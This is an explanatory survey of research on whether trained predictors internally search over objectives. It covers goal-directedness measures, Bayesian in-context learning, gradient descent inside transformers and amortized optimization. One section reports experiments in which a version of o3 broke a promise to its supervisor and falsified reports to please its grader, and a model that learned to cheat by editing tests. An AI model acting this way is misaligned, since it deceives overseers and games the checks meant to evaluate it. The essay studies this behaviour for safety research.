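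For some pairs of objectives, the necessary input is hard to construct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI that answers questions about the weather. Its developers see measurements of temperature, rain and wind but not whether the sun was shining. An honest agent would give its own best guess, while another agent would give the answer that the evaluator would mark as true. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, both agents earn the highest reward. Friedl and colleagues proved that no training strategy whose feedback depends only on behaviour can guarantee the honest agent.

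To tell the two agents apart, we need a question that we know the evaluator gets wrong. If a wind gauge jams at "no wind" and the evaluator trusts it, an honest agent that knows about the fault will estimate the actual wind, while the other agent will answer "no wind". This method doesn't work for questions where nobody can tell whether the evaluator is right.

### Changing beliefs about the scoring

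If experimenters can't find a case where the evaluator is wrong, they may be able to change what the model believes the evaluator rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using four versions of the reasoning model o3 that OpenAI had saved during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning makes outputs more likely if they earn a high score, which in this case came from an automated grader. The training run included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

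Further training on invented memos, articles and style guides changed the model's beliefs about what graders and users prefer. In one experiment, a copy of the model learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python) and that users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learned the reverse. If the first copy then writes more comprehensions than the second, its beliefs about the grader have more influence on its code than its beliefs about users. The documents described preferences but never showed an AI acting on them, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

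Højmark and colleagues gave the grader and another party opposing preferences so that a model could not please both at once. They did this because an earlier design, which described one party at a time, had failed. For example, they had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that EU law favoured comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership would want to follow the law, so it wrote comprehensions.

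If the two copies use comprehensions at rates r₁ and r₂, the measured gap is

log[r₁/(1−r₁)] − log[r₂/(1−r₂)].

A rate of exactly 0 or 1 would make this infinite, so Højmark and colleagues estimated the rates with Laplace's rule.

They compared the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law in pairs, using three features of coding style and 14 sets of coding tasks. Averaged over the tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three parties grew during training. The gaps between those other parties changed much less, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to every party's preferences.

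Another experiment made the model choose between honesty and completing a coding assignment. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it could complete the assignment only by breaking that promise. The documents described the grader and OpenAI's leadership as having opposite preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
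|---|---|---|
| early in training | 40% | 24% |
| late in training | 87% | 9% |

For the early version, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high in the first condition, and for the late version they were about 68 times as high. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify a report.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or the leadership. The measurements usually identified the right target, but the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until it learned to cheat by editing the tests. In one comparison of coding style, this version favoured the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33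 for the original model.

The o3 results rule out some explanations of the late version's behaviour. A fixed habit of finishing tasks would have produced similar rates in both conditions, and an aim of pleasing the leadership would have reversed the difference between them. The model must therefore encode information about the grader's preferences and use it to choose what to do. A model can have an as-if objective without encoding or using such information.

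To have a represented objective, the model must also use that objective to choose among candidate outputs, and the rates don't establish that it does. The model could have learned to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, without comparing alternatives. In one hand-picked transcript, the late version considered an honest answer, predicted that the grader would fail it, and decided to break the promise. The written reasoning looks like a small search, but Højmark and colleagues warn that such reasoning often doesn't correspond clearly to the final action. Their definition also doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal.

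A negative result also would not show that a model has no represented objective. For example, the coin network that scores thirteen candidate forecasts uses a fixed formula, so it would give the same forecasts whatever anyone told it about the scoring. The method can detect an objective only if that objective depends on the beliefs that the experimenters change, such as beliefs about what the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership prefer. A model may also fail to recall the invented documents during a task, a problem that Højmark and colleagues found in more complex settings.

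The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the extra training on documents may have changed the model in unintended ways. The sensitivity also grew during reinforcement learning, when the model was learning from a grader's scores, so the experiment gives little reason to expect it in a network that has only learned to predict.

### Formal measures of goal-directedness

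*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how strongly a system's behaviour points to a goal. It builds on Daniel Dennett's view that attributing goals is justified when it helps to predict behaviour. For a given utility function, the paper considers agents of every level of competence, each behaving as randomly as that level allows. For a single decision, such an agent chooses option d with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility of d), where a larger β means greater competence. The measure is the average log probability that the best-fitting agent gives to the system's actual choices, minus the average log probability that random guessing gives them.

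Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting agent does the same. That agent's average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, while random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

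For the event with probability 0.2 + 0.6a, the measure surprisingly gives a higher score to a predictor that makes the self-consistent forecast than to one that steers the outcome. Suppose the predictor chooses from 0, 0.5 and 1, and its utility is the negative of squared error. A predictor that always steers to 1 scores log 3 − log 2 = 0.41, because 0 and 1 tie for best and the fitted agent chooses them equally often. A predictor that always gives the self-consistent forecast of 0.5 scores log 3 = 1.10, because 0.5 is the only worst option and the measure counts consistently minimizing a utility as equally goal-directed to maximizing it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest an alternative that makes the score negative when a system does worse than chance, which would change 1.10 to −1.10.

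To use the measure, researchers must choose which variables the utility can depend on and be able to run other policies in the same environment. The score is zero if the system can't affect those variables, so a passive forecaster has no measurable goal concerning the event it forecasts. If the utility can depend on the system's own outputs, every deterministic system can get the maximum score, for the same reason that a loss can be tailored to fit any rule. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text.

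They also proved that the measure can't always separate ends from means. If a system can affect a distant target only through some intermediate variable, it scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the target. Because the measure depends only on behaviour, the coin networks would all get the same score, whether they use a table, a formula or a search.

An agent may also score low because it cannot reach a goal it has. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes a later measure by Everitt and colleagues that tries to correct for this. They first estimate an agent's abilities in separate tests, then compare its performance with the best an agent with those abilities could achieve. This measures how fully the agent uses its abilities towards a goal the researchers specify. The critique argues that specifying a goal is itself difficult. A mouse that runs to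 the cheese might want any food, this particular piece, or something to eat later, and each of these goals could give a different score.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask which combinations of goals and beliefs are consistent with everything a system would do, rather than measuring how well one goal fits. An observer who knows the system's complete behaviour imagines an environment that sometimes sends a hidden success signal. If the system's behaviour gives the highest possible chance of at least one success there, the observer may attribute to the system the belief that it is in that environment and the goal of succeeding in it.

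*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) shows that every system has at least one interpretation under which its behaviour is optimal. For any deterministic system, there is an environment in which a single departure from its actual behaviour makes success impossible from then on, so that behaviour is the only optimal one. A system that behaves randomly can also be optimal, but never uniquely, because the deterministic behaviours it mixes would do equally well.

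Goals and beliefs are hard to separate in this framework, as priors and losses were for the coin. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding at the first step but can't tell whether it did. If it succeeded, action A would bring a second success, and if it failed, action B would bring the first. Since a second success adds nothing, the system should choose B, even though A is more likely to succeed now. An observer who ignored the first step might wrongly conclude that the system believed B would probably work.

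McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't show which interpretation is most natural or useful. They suspect the answer has to do with limits on a system's memory and computation, which they have only begun to study.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) adds a requirement about internal states. An observer must supply a decision problem and a description of how a machine's states change, then check whether those states can stand for beliefs about hidden facts and whether the machine's actions are optimal given those beliefs. A machine that counts heads and looks up its forecast in a table could pass this check for the coin, because each count can stand for a posterior distribution. The check would not show whether the machine had compared any candidate forecasts.

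## Looking inside the network for a search over an objective

To find out which of the three coin networks searches, we would have to trace how each one computes its forecasts. Researchers have traced such computations in small transformers and measured how closely these networks' forecasts match those of an exact Bayesian predictor.

### How closely trained networks match Bayesian forecasts

Language models can often pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, although their weights stay fixed. In 2021, Xie and colleagues explained this in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference. They studied transformers that learn from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are random processes whose visible symbols depend on an unobserved state. As Dalal, Misra and Parekh recount in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026), the analysis showed that such a transformer learns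 to infer the hidden concept behind the examples in its prompt. The analysis did not measure how exact the inference was.

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) measured how closely transformers' forecasts match the exact probabilities on tasks where those are known. In one task, each sequence follows a new random one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs and reveals it pair by pair. After twelve pairs, eight outputs remain, so the exact forecast for a new input gives each a probability of 1/8. Training used 100,000 of the roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings, so memorizing them would not help with the test cases. For a transformer with 2.7 million weights, the largest gap between its probability for any event and the exact probability averaged 0.027. In another task, which used a new hidden Markov model for each sequence, the same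 gap averaged 0.018.

Other kinds of network did worse. Simple feed-forward networks of similar size had errors orders of magnitude larger. In a memory task, the network saw 16 pairs of symbols and then had to name the partner of a given symbol. The transformer was right every time. An LSTM, an older design that compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size memory, was right 0.5% of the time, about chance. The Bayesian forecast minimizes the training loss whatever the network's design, but the design affects whether training gets near that minimum.

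A network can also behave like a Bayesian predictor whose prior differs from the one in its training data. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on draws from a fixed collection of urns, each with its own mix of ball types. They compared the transformers' forecasts with those of two Bayesian predictors: a "memorizing" predictor, whose prior covers only the urns in the collection, and a "generalizing" predictor, whose prior covers all the urns the experimenters might have drawn when they made the collection.

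An urn with two types of ball is equivalent to a coin, and the generalizing predictor is then Laplace's rule. Suppose the collection contained only coins with biases 0.3 and 0.7. After seven heads in ten flips, the memorizing predictor would forecast 0.687 and the generalizing predictor 0.667. After nine heads in ten, the forecasts would be 0.700 and 0.833.

Wurgaft and colleagues used eight types of ball. Transformers trained on a few urns behaved like the memorizing predictor, and those trained on many behaved like the generalizing one. Transformers trained on an intermediate number of urns generalized at first, then shifted gradually towards memorizing as training continued. The memorizing predictor almost always has the lower training loss, so the networks that generalized were not the best predictors for their training distribution.

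To explain this pattern, Wurgaft and colleagues described the network's forecast as a weighted average of the two predictors' forecasts. The log odds of the memorizing predictor's weight are

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − C,

where N is the amount of training, ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in average loss, and C is a penalty for its greater complexity. The penalty dominates early in training and the loss advantage later. They estimated complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data, and fitted only three constants: α, γ and one that controls the penalty. In the urn task, the formula's forecasts had an average rank correlation of 0.97 with the network's. They tested the formula only on sequences from the urns used in training. It also needs no access to the weights, so its success says nothing about how the network computes the average.

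Dalal and colleagues tested a harder inference, in which the predictor must work out what kind of rule it faces. In one task, the rule is either a shift, which adds a fixed number to its input and wraps round from 15 to 0, or an arbitrary one-to-one matching of the 16 numbers. The two kinds are equally likely at the start. After two examples that fit the same shift, the probability that the rule is a shift is 15/16, and after three it is 0.995.

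| Task and symbols | Average error in the forecast's uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|
| shift or matching, ordinary numbers | 0.12 |
| shift or matching, symbols relabelled for every sequence | 1.28 |
| self-reversing rule or matching, ordinary or relabelled symbols | 0.01 |

A self-reversing rule satisfies f(f(x)) = x, so a network can recognize one by matching symbols without doing arithmetic. For the shifts with changing labels, each sequence began with a header giving the order of the symbols, so the network had the information it needed. A network 112 times larger still failed. When the experimenters used strange symbols but kept their meanings fixed, the error was only 0.009 bits. Bayes' rule gives equivalent answers under any relabelling, so the failure comes from the procedure the network learned.

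Dalal and colleagues also gave these tasks to leading language models. The models' forecasts moved in the direction Bayes' rule requires, but their error was about 55 times that of the small transformer built for the task. This comparison is rough because the experimenters could see only some of the language models' probabilities.

### Three ways to compute a slope

Even if a predictor's output exactly matches a Bayesian forecast, we can't tell from the match how the predictor computed it. Suppose a predictor is given the data points (x, y) = (1, 2) and (2, 3). Its model is y = wx plus normally distributed noise with variance 1, and its prior for the slope w is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The Bayesian estimate, the posterior mean of w, is 8/6, or about 1.333. At least three procedures can compute this estimate.

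One procedure applies Bayes' rule to each point in turn. The point (1, 2) moves the estimate from 0 to 1 and halves its variance to 1/2. An estimate of 1 predicts y = 2 at x = 2, so its error at the second point is 1. Bayes' rule multiplies this error by 1/3, which depends on the current variance, and adds the result to the estimate, giving 1 + 1/3 = 8/6.

Ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits a line while penalizing large slopes, has a formula for the same number:

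w = Σxy/(Σx² + 1) = (2 + 6)/(1 + 4 + 1) = 8/6.

Gradient descent starts with a guess and improves it. The quantity to minimize is

J(w) = ½(2 − w)² + ½(3 − 2w)² + ½w²,

whose derivative is 6w − 8. With a step size of 0.1, each step replaces w with w − 0.1(6w − 8).

| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope w | 0 | 0.8 | 1.12 | 1.248 | 1.333 |
| J(w) | 6.5 | 2.02 | 1.303 | 1.189 | 1.167 |
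| Forecast of y at x = 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.744 | 4 |

Only gradient descent searches, because it moves through candidate slopes and uses J to determine each step. The ridge formula also gives the slope that minimizes J, but a mathematician did the minimizing when deriving it, much as a designer did the searching for the bottle cap. Applying Bayes' rule also changes the estimate step by step, but each intermediate value is the exact answer for the data so far, not a candidate answer for all the data.

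The difference between gradient descent and the ridge formula can be small. If the step size were 1/6 instead of 0.1, gradient descent would go from 0 to 8/6 in a single step. That step multiplies Σxy by 1/6, just as the ridge formula does.

### Gradient descent inside transformers

The best-known evidence that a trained predictor runs its own optimization comes from von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They trained transformers to predict the next vector in a sequence. In the simplest version, each vector is the previous one multiplied by a matrix W, plus noise. Every sequence has a new random W, so the network has to infer W from the sequence itself. Their hypothesis was that the network fits a matrix Φ to the data in the prompt by gradient descent on

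L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖²,

where sᵢ is the i-th vector and the sum covers all consecutive pairs so far. This objective is the squared error from "predicting" data that the network has already seen.

They first showed that a transformer could do this with suitable weights. A transformer's attention layer computes three things at each position, called a key, a value and a query. In a simplified "linear" layer, the output at the current position is the sum of all the values so far, each multiplied by the product of its key and the current query. For the two data points above, let the keys be the inputs 1 and 2, let the values be 0.1 times the outputs 2 and 3, and let the query be the new input 3. The layer returns

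0.2 × 1 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 × 3 = 2.4,

which is the forecast after one step of gradient descent from a slope of 0. The construction in von Oswald and colleagues works in the same way for vectors and for other starting guesses.

This construction needs each position to hold two consecutive vectors, but an ordinary transformer receives only one per position. The first layer would therefore have to copy the previous vector into the current position, and in trained networks it did. A linear probe could read the previous vector almost perfectly from the first layer's output, and the layer's attention fell almost entirely on the current and previous positions.

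The evidence from the later layers is strongest for the smallest networks. When von Oswald and colleagues gave a single linear attention layer vectors that were already paired, training produced almost exactly the weights of the construction. After fitting the step size and starting guess, they reproduced the layer's outputs perfectly. For six linear layers, they found an expression with 16 parameters per attention head that could replace the original 3,200 with almost no loss of performance. The weights are therefore highly regular, but the researchers found the expression hard to interpret as an optimization procedure.

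They therefore relied on two other kinds of evidence for deep networks. Probes decoded the next vector more accurately from later layers, as one would expect if the layers gradually improved a forecast. The error of networks with three and seven attention layers also fell with longer prompts in almost the same way as the error of a theoretical algorithm with the same number of steps. They had tuned that algorithm for its own best performance, not to imitate the networks, which makes the agreement more impressive.

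However, the layers in the theoretical algorithm for deep networks mainly transform the inputs so that a single gradient step at the end gives nearly the best fit. They don't simply take repeated steps through candidate matrices. In the slope example, this means approximating the factor 1/6 in the ridge formula. Starting from p = 0 and repeatedly replacing p with p + 0.1(1 − 6p) gives 0.1, 0.14 and 0.156. Multiplying these by Σxy = 8 gives 0.8, 1.12 and 1.248, the same slopes as gradient descent on J.

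This procedure iterates on numbers that depend only on the inputs 1 and 2, and it uses the outputs 2 and 3 only at the end. One could call it a search for a number p that satisfies 6p = 1, but it is not a search through slopes that uses squared error to choose the next one. The two procedures give the same forecast after the same number of steps, so error curves alone can't distinguish them. Von Oswald and colleagues think their trained networks combine the two, because probes could decode both the improving forecast and the transformed inputs.

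An intervention could provide stronger evidence. Suppose an engineer changed a network's intermediate slope from 1.12 to 2. If the later layers performed gradient descent on J, they would move the slope to 1.6, then 1.44, and on towards 1.333. A network that merely passed the slope along would leave it at 2.

Von Oswald and colleagues also gave their trained networks a different task. The prompt listed unrelated inputs with their outputs (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, ...), and the network had to predict the output for a new input. Errors fell as the prompt grew longer, so the learned procedure transferred. But it was not the best one for this task, because the first layer still paired every vector with the one before it, so the network also treated y₁ as an input and x₂ as its output.

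For the two data points above, the list would be 1, 2, 2, 3. Pairing every number with the one before it adds the false point (2, 2), which changes the ridge estimate from 1.333 to 12/10 = 1.2. Adding a specially trained marker after each pair improved the real networks' forecasts. So squared error over consecutive vectors still fits the networks' behaviour on the new prompts, although the task now calls for a different objective. A ridge formula applied to the same consecutive pairs would make the same mistake, so the result supports this account of the objective more than it supports a search.

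Later work extends these results. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that, under a condition on how each sequence starts, a one-layer linear transformer learns to perform one step of gradient descent on squared error. Recovering the true distribution of the data requires a stronger condition. Ott's *Context Collapse* (2025) summarizes Akyürek and colleagues' finding that transformers trained on regression can closely match either gradient descent or ridge regression. Ott also studied a small two-layer transformer whose layers share the same weights. Once a prompt has 15 or more examples, the best weights rotate the gradient as well as rescale it, so the learned procedure can differ from textbook gradient descent.

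Most of this theory concerns linear attention and squared error, but language models use softmax attention, which turns the products of keys and queries into positive weights that sum to 1. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) studied a single attention layer that classifies points after seeing labelled examples. They showed that a softmax layer can carry out one step of a more flexible form of gradient descent, with a step size that depends on the prompt, and that layers trained on the task used this solution.

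The formula can also naturally be read as a weighted vote among the labelled examples. Starting from no information, one gradient step gives each class a score equal to the sum of its examples' weights, where examples closer to the new point have larger weights. The layer never computes the loss or compares candidate sets of class scores. Since "one step of gradient descent" and "a weighted vote" describe the same arithmetic, this result gives little reason to say that the layer searches.

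A network that takes several successive steps comes closer to the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer, because the intermediate fits are candidates and squared error determines how each one changes. The candidates are ways of fitting the current prompt, and the network then uses the fit to make its forecast. Von Oswald and colleagues use the term "mesa-optimizer" and describe their networks as a toy model of the phenomenon, adding that characterizing such optimization outside controlled settings will take more work.

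### Networks that infer without gradient descent

Some trained transformers make near-optimal forecasts by means other than a search over an objective. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each chain had ten possible states, and they varied the number of chains in the training set. To find out which parts of a network mattered, they replaced the signal along one connection at a time with its average and measured how much the forecasts changed.

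Networks trained on many chains used an **induction head**. The first attention layer stores the previous state at each position. The second finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came next. If state A has appeared ten times and B followed it seven times, the forecast probability of B is about 0.7. This is the Markov-chain version of reporting a coin's observed frequency of heads.

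Networks trained on fewer chains learned to use what Gibson and colleagues call a **task recognition head**. It turns each pair of neighbouring states into a list of numbers and averages these lists across the sequence. The average indicates which training chain probably produced the sequence, and later parts of the network use it to retrieve that chain's probabilities. When the experimenters inserted the average from a chain B sequence while the network was processing a chain A sequence, its predictions followed chain B. Further tests suggested that the average encodes the posterior probability of each training chain.

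Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorized them without forming an induction head. With more chains, the networks formed an induction head first and later switched to memorizing. Gibson and colleagues estimate that a network trained on more than roughly 7,000 chains would never switch, because it couldn't store and retrieve so many.

They also built a simplified network with only the task recognition mechanism. Given enough chains and a long enough list of numbers, it learned to make nearly the same forecasts for new chains as an induction head. So two different mechanisms can produce the same near-optimal forecasts, and neither proposes candidate forecasts and scores them against an objective. The induction head applies a counting formula, and the task recognition head combines evidence about the source and then decodes it.

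The induction head's first layer does the same copying that von Oswald and colleagues found in their networks, so finding the copying step doesn't show whether gradient descent, retrieval or something else follows it. Von Oswald and colleagues argue against pure retrieval in their task because retrieval's error grows rapidly with the number of dimensions, while the error of a regularized linear fit hardly changes. Their vectors could take any value and so rarely recurred, whereas a Markov chain with ten states constantly returns to the same ones. The two studies are compatible if training on different tasks produces different mechanisms.

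A further challenge comes from networks without attention. Zhang and Xing (2026), in *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, study state space models such as Mamba, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary of it. They argue that in-context learning in these models is better understood as "optimal inference" than as "implicit optimization". Their model updates its summary h by the rule

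hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ,

where xₜ is the new observation and the matrices Aₜ and Bₜ depend on the input. With suitable matrices, this is a Kalman filter, the standard Bayesian method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. The Kalman filter works like the point-by-point procedure for the slope: it multiplies each new error by a factor that reflects the current uncertainty and adds the result to the estimate.

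Zhang and Xing prove that such a model approaches the Bayes-optimal forecast on long sequences if training finds the best possible weights. They also construct tasks with correlated noise where the model beats predictors that minimize squared error on the prompt. But the optimizer they use to represent transformers is weak, because it ignores the order of the observations and estimates a single typical value. The transformers in von Oswald and colleagues' experiments learned how each vector depends on the one before.

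Inference and optimization are also less distinct than the paper's slogan suggests. Zhang and Xing mention other work showing that state space models can implement gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues describe the algorithm in their transformers as finding the most probable parameters under the correct prior. In the slope example, minimizing J and computing the posterior mean are the same task, and the open question is which procedure a particular network uses to do it.

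### Direct and amortized optimization

AI safety researchers use the terms "direct" and "amortized" to distinguish searching for an answer from having learned it. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, a post by Beren from work at the AI company Conjecture, takes the terms from research on Bayesian inference. A **direct** optimizer works out the best response to each new situation as it arises, as a chess program does when it explores a tree of possible moves. An **amortized** optimizer learns a function from situations to good responses and then just evaluates the function. The word "amortized" comes from accounting, and it applies here because training takes a lot of computation, which is spread over many later uses that each take little.

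In notation adapted from a comment on the post, a direct optimizer facing input x computes

g(x) = the output a with the lowest loss L(x, a).

An amortized optimizer computes g(x) = f(x), where f is a network already trained to have a low average loss. A direct optimizer carries out a minimization for each input, whereas an amortized optimizer relies on the one done during training.

Another commenter gave an example from language models. A developer can have a model write many answers and keep the one to which a separate scoring model gives the highest score, which is direct optimization. Or the developer can train the language model on those scores until its first answer tends to score well, which is amortized optimization. Both methods use the same scoring model, but only the first needs to run it after training.

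In the coin example, the table of forecasts and the formula (h+1)/12 are amortized, and the network that scores thirteen candidates is direct. This distinction helps explain how a predictor can be almost Bayes-optimal without searching. Beren points out that, with unlimited computing power, an amortized optimizer would reach the Bayesian posterior over the solutions in its training data, while a direct optimizer would find the best solution to the problem itself. If every player in a collection of chess games makes the same mistake, an ideal amortized predictor trained on those games will reproduce it, though a direct optimizer that knows the rules could avoid it.

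One objection is that the distinction between direct and amortized optimization merely restates the definition of an optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues gave in 2019. A trained model that computes the best output under an internal objective is both a direct optimizer and a mesa-optimizer. Beren's postscript supports this reading, since it describes mesa-optimization as the question of whether amortized training tends to create direct optimizers inside the learned function.

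The objection is right about direct optimization, so calling a network a direct optimizer adds no new test for a search. But the term "amortized" describes how a system that isn't an optimizer under the 2019 definition could still give nearly optimal answers, because the search happened during training. Many systems combine direct and amortized optimization. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, uses learned functions to suggest moves and judge positions, and a tree search to compare them.

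A single system can also be amortized at one level and do direct optimization at another. Von Oswald and colleagues' transformer is amortized as a whole, because training fixed its weights and each forecast takes one pass through its layers. If those layers improve a fit to the prompt step by step, the pass also involves direct optimization. Beren cites the finding that language models can learn to do linear regression as a possible early example.

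Beren expected powerful search within a single pass to be difficult, because current networks have a fixed number of layers and no natural way to explore branching possibilities. One commenter replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs. Others noted that a language model takes its own earlier output as input, so a search can extend over many passes. Reasoning models such as o3 generate long intermediate text before answering, and the o3 transcript about breaking a promise may show such a search.

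### Inference as minimizing free energy

One mathematical identity can make it look as though every system that infers must also optimize. Active inference, Friston's research programme, describes perception as the minimization of a quantity called **variational free energy**. Let q be any probability distribution over the slope w. Its free energy is

F(q) = E_q[log q(w) − log p(w, data)],

where p(w, data) is the prior density of w multiplied by the likelihood of the data, and E_q is the average over slopes drawn from q. Writing p(w, data) as the posterior density times p(data) gives

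F(q) = D(q, posterior) − log p(data).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. Since log p(data) doesn't depend on q, free energy is lowest when q is the posterior. Every system that computes an exact posterior therefore minimizes free energy for its model of the data.

The slope example shows how little this implies about the computation. The posterior is normal with mean 8/6 and variance 1/6. If q is normal with the same variance and mean m, then

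F = 3(m − 8/6)² + 3.90 = J(m) + 2.73.

Free energy and J thus differ only by a constant. Gradient descent on free energy with a step size of 0.1 passes through 0, 0.8, 1.12 and 1.248, as before. The ridge formula directly gives 8/6, the value that minimizes free energy. Both procedures minimize free energy in the sense that their final answer makes it as low as possible, but only gradient descent uses free energy to find that answer.

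Statisticians use free energy in both direct and amortized methods. In the direct method, they start with a guess for q and adjust it separately for each new data set to lower the free energy, which is a search. In the amortized method, they train a network on many data sets to output the mean and variance of q in a single pass. The training loss is the average free energy, but the trained network only evaluates a function. The description "it minimizes free energy" is true of both methods when they work well.

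The free energy also depends on a model that an analyst must supply. If the prior for w had variance 2 instead of 1, the posterior mean would be 8/5.5, or 1.455, and the free energy would have a different minimum. So saying that a predictor minimizes free energy for a given model is another way of saying that its outputs are the Bayesian ones under that model.

Oursland (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models*, makes a related claim, that optimization and inference are "the same process". The argument starts from a function of several numbers d₁, d₂ and so on, each of which measures how badly one explanation fits the data:

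L = log(e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂) + …).

The derivative of L with respect to dⱼ is −rⱼ, where rⱼ is the posterior probability of explanation j if all explanations were equally likely at first. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 0.3 or 0.7, and it lands heads in seven of ten flips. Let dⱼ be the negative log likelihood of explanation j. The posterior probabilities are then 0.033 and 0.967, and the derivatives are −0.033 and −0.967.

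A program that calculates 0.967 from Bayes' rule has therefore calculated the size of a derivative, but it hasn't moved anything in the direction of that derivative. According to Oursland, the movement happens during training, when these posterior probabilities determine how strongly each example changes the weights. For attention, Oursland writes that this process operates "across training, not within a single forward pass". After training, the network still computes attention weights for every prompt, but they no longer change the network's own weights.

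## Judging arguments about mesa-optimization

Researchers have traced how some small transformers compute their forecasts, but the models people worry about are far larger. Whether those models contain mesa-optimizers is still mostly a matter of argument. The argument from admissibility starts from how well a model infers, whereas most others start from the task, the training process or the hypotheses an ideal predictor would consider.

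### From admissibility to a mesa-objective

The most defensible version of the argument that good inference implies an implicit objective starts from low training loss. A predictor with low training loss is nearly Bayes-optimal for its training distribution, so it behaves as if it had an objective. But a mesa-optimizer must represent its objective internally, and the argument includes no reason to think the predictor does. The coin networks that use a table or a formula are counterexamples, because they predict well without representing an objective.

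People worry that mesa-optimizers might change the world to suit their objectives. Even if the predictor did represent the loss, its output a would have no effect on the state θ in the theorem's set-up. The loss ranks forecasts for a given coin, and the theorem never uses it to compare one coin with another.

After seven heads in ten flips, Laplace's forecast has an expected squared error of 0.017. If the predictor could swap the coin for one with two heads, it could forecast 1 and have no error. Adding 0.1θ to the loss would leave every forecast unchanged but make the two-headed coin worse than the original. The expected loss would be 0.084 with the original coin, 0.1 with a two-headed coin and 0 with a two-tailed one. Admissibility doesn't distinguish between the two losses, so we can't infer from it that the predictor has a reason to swap the coin, or which coin it would choose.

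An analyst could try to repair this by letting the state describe how the world responds to each forecast, so that outputs by definition cannot change the state and the loss can include their effects. But good inference then no longer guarantees admissibility. In the example where publishing a forecast changed the event's probability, the self-consistent forecast of 0.5 had a higher expected squared error than a forecast of 1. If the world can respond only in that way, the accurate forecaster is inadmissible even though its inference is perfect.

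### Varied tasks and short programs

The 2019 case for expecting mesa-optimizers doesn't use the complete class theorem. In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked which tasks and training methods would lead a model to learn to search. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a model doesn't need to learn to search to play it. The best chess and Go programs of the time relied on a tree search that programmers had written. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network without one would plausibly have to learn something similar to play chess well.

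Their main consideration is variety. They measure optimization power in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training has P bits to spend. If it spends them all on tuning responses directly, each situation gets P/N bits. Training can instead spend f(x) bits on building a search that applies x bits to whatever situation comes up. Each situation then gets a total of

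(P − f(x))/N + x.

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second doesn't, because the model can use its whole search on the current situation. Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified. The table uses P = 1,000 and f(x) = x².

| Kinds of situation | Bits per situation without a search | Best x | Bits per situation with that search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 1 | 500.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 5 | 102.5 |
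| 50 | 20 | 25 | 32.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 31.6 | 31.6 |

With two kinds of situation, the search hardly matters. With a hundred, training does best to spend everything on it.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. For predictors, the most important one is that different situations have nothing in common. A thousand coins with different biases don't fit this assumption, because the formula (h+1)/(n+2) works for all of them. Gibson and colleagues trained networks on varied sequences from many Markov chains, and the networks learned to count what had followed the current state. The variety favoured a procedure that adapts to each new sequence, but that procedure was a counting formula, not a search. Chess may be different because nobody knows a short formula for good moves.

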